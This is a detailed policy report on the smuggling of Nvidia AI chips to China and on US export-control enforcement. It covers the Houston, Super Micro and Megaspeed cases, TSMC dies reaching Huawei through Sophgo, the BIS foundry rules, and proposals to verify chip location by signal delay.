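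The Houston ring took that risk even for shipments to Canada, where a truthful declaration would probably have needed no licence either. The most likely reason is that it had lost the shipment in Atlanta. Its first adapter declarations date from March 2025, a few weeks after BIS detained those boards. The ring may have concluded that the words "Nvidia" and "H200" attracted attention whatever the destination. Under the new licence rule, exporters who truthfully declare shipments to Malaysia or Thailand must apply for a licence, so misdescription may well become more common.

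Court cases could also understate how common false descriptions already are, because a box of GPUs labelled "adapters" leads to no case if customs officers never open it. A correctly described server shipped to Kuala Lumpur at least leaves an export record, which investigators can later compare with payments and ask the Malaysian buyer about. But false descriptions would have to be many times more common than the known cases suggest to account for as much value as false destinations, and the buyers in the largest cases had little need to misdescribe the goods.

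The two kinds of lie call for different checks. An officer could have identified the Houston goods by opening one box, and even the declarations were odd, with a blank ECCN and an exporter that had no real office. A box from Earthmade would presumably have contained the servers listed on the invoice, so detecting that scheme required finding out who was paying, or visiting the declared user in Malaysia and asking to see the machines.

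### Nvidia's claim about its checks

Citing the Thai case, an Nvidia spokesperson told The Daily Signal that "our due diligence process works well" and that the would-be smugglers had tried several times but received no GPUs from Nvidia. If that is accurate, the company's checks worked in this case. There may be others like it, because a buyer whom Nvidia turns away at the start is less likely to appear in an indictment.

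But the claim covers only Nvidia's own sales, which are mainly to server builders and other partners. In the Houston case, the chips came from Lenovo and a retailer in Massachusetts. Earthmade was a reseller, and the Tampa defendants allegedly included a distributor. In most of these cases, Nvidia could truthfully say that the smugglers had not received GPUs from it, although the chips reached China.

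Lenovo's checks did not stop Hsu. The company told The Wire China that it had made an ordinary domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. That is a fair defence under the knowledge standard if nothing looked suspicious, but Hao Global had been inactive for a decade and then ordered thousands of chips from a vacant office. BIS published its red flags for chip sales only in May 2025, after most of these orders, but a visit to the office would have raised questions in 2024. Grunewald told the magazine that Nvidia isn't to blame when a server builder fails to check its customers, and asked whether Lenovo should have done more.

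The Keelung case is harder for Nvidia to explain as a partner's failure, because one of its own managers is among the accused. The declared purchase was for 130 servers, and orders of more than eight required on-site checks, according to Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). If the charges are true, people inside Nvidia, Super Micro and a distributor helped the order through, and checks that rely on those employees would have been of little use. Taiwan's border officials stopped 56 of the servers after the companies' own checks had let all 130 through.

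## The Super Micro case: diverted servers and staged inspections

The Super Micro managers charged in Keelung worked in sales at the company's Taiwan branch. Prosecutors in New York have charged one of Super Micro's founders, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who was a director and the senior vice president for business development when agents arrested him in March 2026. He allegedly helped arrange the sale of about $2.5 billion of servers to a Southeast Asian company that was secretly buying for customers in China.

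The March indictment also named Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in Super Micro's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The indictment refers to Super Micro only as a US manufacturer, but the company has confirmed its connection with all three men. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang is a fugitive, as is Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman whom prosecutors added to the case on 8 December, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With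 Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Sun's plea makes it very likely that a conspiracy existed, since a conspiracy requires more than one person. But it does not establish what Liaw, Chang or Shao did, so the claims about them below are allegations.

### Company-1

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives at the Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the court papers, what to order from Super Micro. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own site in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The group used encrypted messaging apps to discuss quantities,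 delivery addresses in China and ways to keep Super Micro's compliance staff from finding out.

Company-1's large orders from Southeast Asia were plausible because data centres were multiplying there. The orders needed no licence unless the buyer or its parent had its headquarters in China. Company-1 did order and pay for the servers, but it lied about who would use them, and the defendants allegedly helped its executives prepare the false records.

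The scheme began around October 2023, the month BIS extended the controls to the chips Nvidia had made for China. The servers contained H100s, H200s and, later, the newer B200s. At roughly $250,000 per eight-chip server, $2.5 billion would have bought about 10,000 servers.

The best-documented period is the roughly three weeks from late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers assembled in the United States allegedly went to China through Company-1. That would be about 2,000 machines at the same price. Prosecutors have not explained the rush. One possible reason is that the worldwide licence rule of January 2025 was due to take effect on 15 May, and until a few days earlier a buyer in Southeast Asia could not have known that BIS would drop it. Prosecutors have not said how much of the other $2 billion worth of servers reached China, so estimates of total smuggling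 have to discount it.

The Washington Times (2026) suggests that the case may be hard to prosecute because the Trump administration has since allowed some H200 sales to China. The policy change seems a weak defence, because exports to China needed a licence in 2025, nobody in the scheme had one, and H200 exports still need one today. The B200 is also well above the performance ceiling for case-by-case review. The policy change might matter more at sentencing, where the defence could argue that the harm was smaller than prosecutors claim.

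### How Super Micro's checks failed

As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance team put holds on shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which draws on the text of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Compliance staff could stop shipments to suspicious customers, but Liaw was a founder and board member responsible for developing new business.

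Company-1 also had to account for where it kept its servers. At about 10 kilowatts each, 10,000 servers would need about 100 megawatts, as much as a large data centre. Chang allegedly helped to produce false lease agreements to make it appear that Company-1 had enough data centre space. The accused in Keelung had a similar problem with only 130 servers. The telecoms company they named as the site did not have enough electricity or bandwidth, and they allegedly concealed this from Nvidia, according to Focus Taiwan.

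The Keelung case also shows how the two companies ordinarily checked buyers, at least in Taiwan. A buyer had to be on Nvidia's list of approved customers, document the end user and promise not to resell. For larger orders, salespeople and technicians from both companies had to carry out on-site checks. Using salespeople is a weakness because they usually have a stake in the sale going through, and Liaw and Chang both worked on the commercial side.

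Super Micro audited Company-1 in August 2025, and its compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say that the auditors were looking at "dummy" servers, non-working replicas set out in a warehouse that Company-1 had rented, and that the real ones had already gone to China. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and worked with Company-1's executives to control access. KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, reports that one auditor was away from the site at entertainment paid for by Company-1, and that Sun sent him photos and videos of the replicas.

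Even if all 2,107 machines had been real, they would have been only about a fifth of the 10,000 or so servers that Company-1 bought over the two years, although some of those orders may have come after August and others may have been outside the audit's scope. The count is close to the 2,000 machines that $510 million would have bought, so the replicas may have been standing in for the spring shipments, but that is only a guess based on prices.

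The auditors would have done better to ask why the machines were in a warehouse at all. New AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, and a buyer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them normally wants them running. Unlike replicas, two thousand working servers would have drawn about 20 megawatts, needed cooling and produced an electricity bill. BIS had published its advice on checking a customer's power and cooling three months earlier, so Super Micro had a reason to ask.

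Super Micro presents itself as a victim. It put Liaw and Chang on leave in March and ended its relationship with Sun. Liaw then resigned from the board. In a letter to stakeholders, the chief executive, Charles Liang, said the men had deceived the company. Its independent directors opened an investigation with a law firm and a consultancy. In August 2026 the company fired several employees and said senior management had known nothing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation into $2.5 billion China AI chip*. The company must be excluding Liaw, who was part of senior management until March. The claim may also give the company limited legal protection, because BIS can treat one employee's knowledge as the company's.

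### The inspection in December 2025

The Commerce Department, of which BIS is part, planned its own end-use check on Company-1's servers for December 2025. On 18 December, the day before the visit, a camera recorded Sun and another broker unboxing replicas, including some that Super Micro's auditors had seen in August. They used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, then put the replicas back in Super Micro's boxes. EconoTimes reports that Sun also answered questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm representing the buyer.

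Inspectors rely on serial numbers to confirm that the machines in front of them are the ones on the invoice. In this case the numbers were on stickers, which can be moved from one box to another. An official could have read every label correctly and matched the list to the sales records without seeing a real server. To confirm that the servers were real, the official would have had to open a box and start the machine, which takes time and a technician.

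Sun also benefited from knowing when the officials were coming, as the buyers of German rifles had, and he had at least a day to prepare. The conspirators still had replicas from August, so the second inspection was easier to defeat than the first.

It is unclear whether the replicas fooled the federal officials who inspected the warehouse in December. Prosecutors describe the trick as an attempt to pass the inspection, and the indictment followed three months later. According to Scribner (2026), in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 8 December 2026 that the investigation had been going on "for over a year". It had therefore begun before the inspection, and the officials may already have had reason to doubt what they were shown. The replicas do seem to have fooled Super Micro's compliance team, or at least those members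 who were not in on the scheme.

### What exposed the scheme

When prosecutors announced the March charges, they did not explain what had first led them to Company-1. Press reports may have helped. In October 2025 the New York Times published an article about Megaspeed, the Singaporean neocloud whose missing chips Epoch AI counted, under a headline about whether China was buying banned Nvidia chips. The holds and audits at Super Micro would also have left records in the company's files, and Super Micro says it is cooperating.

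The camera footage seems to have turned the suspicion into a criminal case, and it is the strongest evidence made public. A reseller can say he believed his customer, and under the knowledge standard that may be enough. But an honest buyer would have no reason to acquire thousands of imitation servers or change their serial numbers the night before an inspection. The attempt to hide the diversion therefore left better evidence than the diversion itself. Sun's fourth count, conspiring to obstruct justice, was not among the March charges and probably concerns this episode.

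Messages between the defendants are the other main source. Prosecutors quote exchanges between Liaw and Shao from April 2025 onwards, which are damaging if quoted fairly. They allege that Liaw knew exactly who the real buyers were, and the messages are the most direct evidence of that.

Sun may become a third source. His plea agreement, which EconoTimes dates to 12 November, requires him to give information and testify if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York until his sentencing on 8 September 2027, four months after Liaw is due in court, so the judge should be able to consider his help. Prosecutors charged Shao exactly two months after Sun's plea. Sun's cooperation may have contributed, but prosecutors could also have taken the messages from Liaw's phone. A defence lawyer will point out that Sun has a lot to gain by blaming the others.

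### Megaspeed's alleged role

The superseding indictment connects Liaw with Megaspeed for the first time. The fullest account is Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), a digest of Associated Press reporting and Justice Department material. Super Micro's compliance staff put a hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025. According to prosecutors, Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not be a customer because of these compliance checks. Liaw allegedly responded by having Sun order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company. Liaw wrote in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

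Shao allegedly paid for the servers and arranged their shipment to China. He owns several companies, including one that develops components for Chinese missiles and radar, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors accuse him of using his companies as fronts to hide that he was ordering for Megaspeed and for customers in China, including a conglomerate with ties to the military. If the allegations are true, the Japanese company and Shao's firms both stood between Super Micro and Megaspeed, and the customers in China were another step removed.

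Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025. A month later Liaw told Shao that Super Micro was starting to take orders for Nvidia servers and asked, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?" This suggests that Liaw still saw Shao as a good customer after both Super Micro and Nvidia had refused to deal with Megaspeed. It does not show that the 256 servers were for Megaspeed, since Shao allegedly bought for others too.

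Company-1 and Megaspeed are probably different companies, though some coverage treats them as parts of one scheme. Super Micro had Megaspeed on hold from February 2025, and Sun described Megaspeed as a company that could not become a customer. Company-1 remained a customer, received the $510 million worth of servers that spring and was audited in August.

The distinction affects how much of Megaspeed's shortfall the Japanese order could explain. Before the new charges, Bloomberg had reported that about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed had imported were missing. At eight chips a server, the Japanese order would account for a little over 8,000 of them, or about a sixth. But if the Japanese company was the importer, the order would account for none of them, because those servers would never have been in Megaspeed's import records. Their chips would be in addition to the missing 50,000.

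The gap could have an innocent explanation, since some of the chips may have been in transit, in storage or at data centres that Nvidia did not visit. But 50,000 chips would fill more than 6,000 servers, and Megaspeed should be able to show an auditor where they are. The company says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and is conducting an internal inquiry. Prosecutors have not charged it. The indictment refers several times to an "Owner-1" who appears to match Alice Huang, Megaspeed's chief executive until 2025, but it does not name her or accuse her of wrongdoing.

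Nvidia says it has found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers so in early December and promised to "get to the bottom" of it. He also testified that Nvidia had blacklisted Megaspeed because it would not open some of its boxes. The two statements are compatible, since a seller can refuse a customer on suspicion alone. But after what Sun did in the warehouse, a closed box is not evidence that there is a server inside, and a company with nothing to hide would lose little by opening it.

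Huang also has a personal stake in the events he describes. He has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, and he told senators that it continued after Nvidia had blacklisted her company. He resigned over the revelations in November, and the board reinstated him within two weeks. Blanche has said the Justice Department has no evidence that Huang broke the law. The charges do not accuse him or Nvidia of taking part.

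Huang also testified, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026), that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because the chips probably leaked from its "customer's customer's customer". This describes many small cases fairly but fits this one badly. Super Micro, one of whose founders is the main defendant, is Nvidia's direct customer, and Company-1 was only one step further down. Nvidia also knew Megaspeed well enough to count the chips at its sites. It could see these parts of the chain, even if it could not see the buyers in China.

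### Why customs had little to catch

When the servers left the United States, every statement that a customs officer could check may have been accurate. The boxes contained the Super Micro servers listed on the invoice, and the codes could have been correct too. The exporter was a well-known manufacturer, shipping the goods first to its own site in Taiwan and then to a real company in Southeast Asia that had ordered them. X-raying or opening a box would have confirmed the paperwork, which was not true of the Houston ring's "adapters".

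The Washington Times reports false shipping documents that supposedly made it look as if the goods had gone to Super Micro. The Justice Department's summary of the March charges mentions no such documents, and the newspaper may have misunderstood the leg through Taiwan. If the newspaper is right, someone comparing the shipping papers with Super Micro's stock records could have found the discrepancy, but an officer looking at one shipment would have had little evidence of a problem.

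Customs had its best chance to catch the servers when they left Southeast Asia. By then they were in unmarked boxes, and someone had to declare the contents. Malaysian officers found AI servers declared as components in 2026, so a search at this point can work. But it depends on a country that did not write the American controls and may have little reason to search shipments to enforce them.

Company-1's claim to be the end user was false from the first order, and a careful look at its leases and electricity supply could have disproved it before anything shipped. Its later claim that it still had the servers became false only when they left for China, so nobody could have tested it in advance. When Super Micro tried to check in August, it had to rely on what was in a rented warehouse and on an auditor who was not on site.

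## Huawei dies made at TSMC for another customer

Huawei, the Chinese technology company, allegedly obtained more computing capacity than the Super Micro scheme did, without the warehouse, unmarked boxes and logistics company that scheme needed to get servers into China. Another company placed the order with TSMC, a foundry, which makes chips to its customers' designs. A foundry produces dies, the bare silicon of chips, which still need memory and packaging before they can go into a computer.

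### How the match came to light

TSMC says it stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US sanctions. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor that competes with Nvidia's, and found a die from TSMC. According to DIGITIMES Asia's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*, TSMC notified the US Commerce Department. The article also mentions a suspicious order for a chip resembling the processor, so it is unclear whether TSMC had noticed a problem on its own.

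Two people familiar with the US investigation told Reuters that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer (The Japan Times, 2025). TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo replied on its website that it had never had a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei (Clarke, *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*).

Sophgo was a plausible customer. It designs AI chips for tasks such as video analysis, and the head of Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines, reportedly co-founded it. heise's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators* points out that Bitmain depends on TSMC's modern factories, so Bitmain would have had a lot to lose by helping Huawei.

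The match is good evidence that dies from Sophgo's order ended up in Huawei's processors, but it is weaker evidence of how they got there. According to the Reuters account in TechSpot, Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC. US officials and members of Congress treat Sophgo as a front company on this basis. Sophgo has not withdrawn its denial, and no court has tested the account.

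### How much computing capacity the dies hold

Published counts differ. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*). In December 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote of nearly 3 million chips (the committee's *Chinese Chip Production Lags Far Behind U.S. Thanks To American Export Controls*, 2025).

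Converting dies into H100e requires an assumption about each die's performance. Huawei's newer Ascend 910C combines two of these dies, and analysts usually estimate that it performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 390 trillion per die. An H100 performs about 990 trillion, so one die is worth roughly 0.4 H100e. Epoch AI converts Nvidia chips in much the same way, which makes this the comparable figure.

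Comparing whole systems gives a lower value. According to a press report quoted by the House Select Committee on China (2025), White House officials found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of the company's 910C chips, performed as well as an Nvidia rack with 72 Blackwell chips. If a Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100e, the rack equals 180 H100e. Dividing that by the Huawei system's 768 dies gives 0.23 H100e per die.

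| Dies | At 0.23 H100e per die | At 0.4 H100e per die |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 470,000 | 800,000 |
| 3 million | 700,000 | 1.2 million |

Packaging ruins some dies. If Huawei lost a quarter of them, which is a guess, the range becomes 350,000 to 900,000 H100e. Epoch's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100e, so this one customer's order probably supplied computing power of the same magnitude as all the smuggled chips.

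The upper half of the range looks too high for processors actually running by then, because Epoch's figures imply that China's legally imported and home-made capacity, including Nvidia's H20s, totaled only about 1.1 million H100e. Huawei may not have used up the dies. When TechInsights took apart several samples of the 910C in 2025, it still found TSMC dies, along with parts from Samsung and SK Hynix and an older type of high-bandwidth memory (Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025)). AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, and BIS added controls on it in December 2024, so a shortage could have left dies in storage. About half a million H100e in use seems a reasonable guess.

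The dies were also cheap. Moolenaar valued the wafers (the silicon discs that dies are cut from) at roughly $500 million in a letter to BIS published by the House Select Committee on China (2026). That is $170 to $250 per die, compared with about $31,000 per chip in the Super Micro case. Huawei still had to pay for memory and packaging, but dollar values are a poor measure of how much computing capacity has leaked.

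### An unsettled penalty

US law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. The maximum on $500 million of wafers is therefore $1 billion, and Reuters' sources gave a figure of "$1 billion or more" in April 2025. In December 2025 Moolenaar praised the Commerce Department for holding TSMC accountable, but he named no fine and may have meant the investigation itself. He still called the penalty "potential" in August 2026, and no settlement appears to have followed.

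BIS sometimes imposes the maximum penalty. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chip factory equipment, agreed to pay $252 million over 56 shipments worth about $126 million to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC (Fenwick, *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC*, 2026). TSMC can argue for a smaller penalty because, by most accounts, its customer deceived it. TSMC has also cut ties with other firms over similar concerns, according to Moolenaar. BIS blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, along with 15 other entities in China and Singapore.

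### Nothing to find at the border

Sophgo allegedly misstated the end user by ordering the dies as its own product when they were for Huawei. It may also have misdescribed the dies. By the BIS formula, a die that does 390 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores about 6,200, above the 4,800 threshold. Since at least November 2023, a chip like that has needed a licence for any buyer in China, including Sophgo, so either Sophgo understated the performance or TSMC misjudged it.

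As with Super Micro's servers, the contents of a box would probably have matched the paperwork. The dies went from Taiwan to China, so US customs never saw them, and no one at an airport works out a die's performance from its surface. The diversion happened inside China, when one Chinese company passed the dies to another. Huawei assembled the finished processors there, so no one had to smuggle them in.

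Location tracking would have missed this too. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress under which AI chips could not be exported without a built-in way to check their location. The chip's designer, which also writes its software, would have to build this in, and here the designer was allegedly Huawei. Even if a die had reported its location accurately, that location would have been China, its declared destination.

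A foundry knows more about a chip than customs does, but its knowledge is limited. In October 2023 BIS told foundries to treat an order as suspicious if the product would contain both more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the control thresholds. A customer could also order a smaller die and have another company combine it with others, as Huawei does in the 910C. Some contracts barred foundries from analysing a customer's design files, and it is hard to determine a chip's performance from those files anyway.

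### The foundry rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security responded by no longer relying on what an unknown customer says about its chip. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule, took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. It covers logic chips made with 16/14-nanometre or more advanced processes. Foundries and packagers must presume that any such chip falls under 3A090.a, and so needs a licence, unless they can overcome the presumption in one of three ways.

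The first depends on who designed the chip. BIS listed 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Sony, and a foundry may accept their own classification of a chip. Designers in a second group, called "authorised", qualify without individual vetting if they are headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries, have no Chinese parent, and give the foundry information for it to pass to BIS every quarter.

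The other two ways depend on a transistor count, which must normally be below 30 billion for the finished package. Either the foundry packages the chip and verifies the count, or one of 24 approved packagers does both. BIS chose these measures because someone other than the customer can verify them. The foundry knows which manufacturing process it used and can get the count from the packager.

This would very likely have stopped Sophgo's order. A Chinese company cannot be an approved or authorised designer, and the dies would have had to go to a trusted packager rather than to Huawei. Otherwise, TSMC would have needed a licence, whatever Sophgo had told it.

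The rule had a legal weakness, because it told foundries how to classify a chip but the worldwide licence requirement for that classification came from another rule issued the same month, which BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued in July 2026 that this had "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of what made it effective. Moolenaar, a Republican, called it an ambiguity and said that, as far as his committee knew, foundries including TSMC had followed the rule.

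A repeat of Sophgo's order would have needed a licence even under Warren's reading, because the older controls on China still applied. The gap was in orders from front companies in places like Singapore or Malaysia. The head of BIS testified that supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would still be a violation, but that rule helps only if the foundry can tell the company is a front.

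### What changed in November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the presumption in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that also extended licensing to five transit countries. Foundries and packagers can no longer use the transistor count for a designer if it is based, or its ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Russia or other countries in three of BIS's restricted groups, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. According to the Korean trade journalist 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, this leaves such companies only the route for approved or authorised designers. Chinese companies cannot take that route either, so in practice they need a licence for every chip of this kind.

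According to the Korean report, the purpose is to stop Chinese-backed shell companies in South-East Asia from splitting an AI chip into parts that each stay under the limit. That is a real risk, but the 2025 rule already counted all the transistors in the finished package, which makes splitting harder. BIS's own summary puts more emphasis on oversight of companies in these countries that use chip factories elsewhere. BIS may simply have wanted to know who the designers were.

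The change mostly affects chips unrelated to AI. Chips for phones, televisions and cars use the 16/14-nanometre generation, which is about a decade old. Within days, TSMC had reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*). Small designers that had never obtained approval relied most on the transistor count, so the change also worries Samsung's foundry business and the Korean packagers.

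Ownership is the easiest thing left to lie about. A company in Taiwan that hides a Chinese parent could still pass as an authorised designer, and the foundry would have to detect this with a questionnaire. The questionnaire covers, among other things, whether there are doubts about the designer's legitimacy, whether it appears on US restriction lists and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. Any unresolved "yes" is a red flag.

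This easier status was due to narrow in April 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that, a designer must have applied for full approval to count as authorised, and its status lapses 180 days after it applies. BIS officials themselves will then have to examine the designer's ownership and record, as they would have had to with Sophgo if TSMC had asked for a licence.

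## Verifying the location of chips by signal delay

BIS wrote the foundry rule for dies that a manufacturer has yet to deliver, but most smuggled chips are finished Nvidia products diverted after a sale that looked lawful. A visit to the declared site can mislead, as it did when Super Micro's auditors counted replicas. Researchers have worked out another way to check on a chip after delivery, which relies on the speed of light and a secret key inside the chip rather than on a sticker.

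### How a reply bounds the distance

Advanced AI chips already contain such a key. Each chip has its own and can use it to prove its identity to another computer, which engineers call attestation. The proposal adds a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place that times the chip's replies. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and notes how long the exchange took. If it took a time t, the chip's distance d from the landmark satisfies

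d ≤ ct/2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km a second, which no signal can exceed. The formula divides by two because the signal travels out and back. The number sent to the chip is new each time, so an old reply cannot be reused.

Singapore and Shenzhen are about 2,600 km apart, so a signal would need about 17 milliseconds (ms) for the round trip even in a straight line through empty space. Internet traffic mostly runs through glass fibre, where light moves at about two thirds of its speed in empty space, so a more realistic minimum is 26 ms. Suppose a company says its servers are in Kuala Lumpur, roughly 300 km from Singapore, and a Singapore landmark gets a signed reply in 8 ms. The chip is then at most 1,200 km away and cannot be in Shenzhen. It cannot be in Hainan, China's island province, either, because Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore and a reply from there would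 take at least 13 ms.

A quick reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, because a busy network or an indirect route also adds time. If an internet provider sent the Kuala Lumpur traffic through another country and the reply took 30 ms, the chip could be anywhere within 4,500 km, which includes most of China.

The idea comes largely from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compares it with satellite positioning, which is far more precise but easy to falsify and unreliable inside data centres. A later plan for implementing the method, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, adds several steps. The landmarks first time messages to one another to learn how delay relates to distance on real networks. The chip's owner then has to let their messages through its firewall. An ordinary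 processor in the server handles the connection and passes on what the GPU has signed.

Once the chip's identity is established, several landmarks near its claimed location each send it a series of short messages, typically 20, and keep only the fastest reply time. Congestion can only add time, so the fastest reply is the most informative. The chip signs before the timing starts, since each millisecond spent on a signature would otherwise add 150 km to the estimated distance. Together, the distances from the landmarks give a region where the chip probably is. The landmarks repeat the measurements over hours or days before anyone treats an odd result as suspicious.

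Limits learned from real networks are tighter than those set by the speed of light, but less certain. The plan sets them so that about 95% of test measurements fall inside.

Nearby locations are hard to tell apart by signal delay. Johor Bahru, in Malaysia, is about 25 km from central Singapore, and light in fibre covers the round trip in a quarter of a millisecond. Routers and servers along the way can easily add more than that, and the amount varies from one message to the next. A landmark in Singapore will therefore get much the same reading from a chip in either city. This hardly matters for detecting smuggling to China, which is far from both, but if a licence names a particular building, a company could move servers between the two cities without a noticeable change in the readings.

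Taiwan is a harder case, since Taipei is only about 250 km from the Chinese city of Fuzhou. To rule out Fuzhou for certain, a landmark in Taipei would need a reply in under 1.7 ms. This is possible if the landmark is close to the data centre and the connection is direct, so the implementation plan recommends placing landmarks densely near the borders of restricted countries.

### Accuracy, cost and the H100 prototype

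IAPS estimates the precision of such methods at 10 to 1,000 km. One published experiment found a median error below 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and another reached similar precision in the United States with 450. Smugglers have been most active in other regions, however. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists as open questions how accurate the methods can be in and around countries under export controls, how to limit false alarms, and how to cover millions of chips. An error of several hundred kilometres would still be small enough to distinguish Malaysia from Shenzhen.

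The estimated cost is low. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of chipmakers' updates to the firmware (the chips' built-in software) at less than $1 million, and the cost of the landmarks at $2.5–12.5 million a year. The annual figure corresponds to 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. At the prices in the Super Micro case, $12.5 million would buy about 50 AI servers. Both estimates come from researchers who favour the idea, and neither includes the cost of investigating suspicious readings.

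A prototype of the method has already run on Nvidia's H100. Transformer reports that the demonstration used rented Google Cloud servers as landmarks, which suggests that the method doesn't need a special network. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary. It is good evidence that a chip already on sale can sign a challenge and answer in time, but little evidence of how the method would work with a million chips or unwilling owners.

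Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is more reserved than IAPS. Its *Tracking AI Chips* concludes that such a system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost", generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also warns that the method has serious shortcomings that the debate has neglected.

CSET compared five kinds of check, including video inspections, inventory software and sending chips in by post. Only signal delay and physical inspection met its four criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Its researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare these two on cost. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, said in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario. That is a strong result for signal delay, but it comes from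 a model, and no one has yet run such a system against real smugglers. CSET would still use inspections to follow up leads from signal delay.

According to IAPS, adversaries with enough skill and money could still falsify a reading, although a registry of chips would probably make this impractical at scale for anyone but a state. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes a further safeguard that recognises a GPU by the physical quirks of its hardware instead of a stored key. In small tests, it re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy.

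### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built a tool on the same principle. Fudzilla's *Nvidia cooks up chip-tracking tech* (2025) describes it as optional software that uses the GPUs' built-in security features and the signal delay between a chip and Nvidia's servers to indicate which country the chip is in. Nvidia originally developed it to let data centre operators monitor the performance of their machines.

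The tool, Fleet Intelligence, was to work first on the Blackwell generation, while Nvidia examined options for the older Hopper and Ampere generations, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech*, a summary of a Reuters report. The H100s, H200s and A100s in the Houston case belong to those older generations. Nvidia released the tool generally in May 2026, free of charge. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) lists its functions as a live view of the GPUs, health monitoring and integrity validation. Integrity validation uses cryptography to check that a GPU is genuine and unaltered.

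Nvidia made the tool compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States on 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive was due to appear before Congress. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool monitors more than 100,000 data centre GPUs and that Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the records feed into BIS audits.

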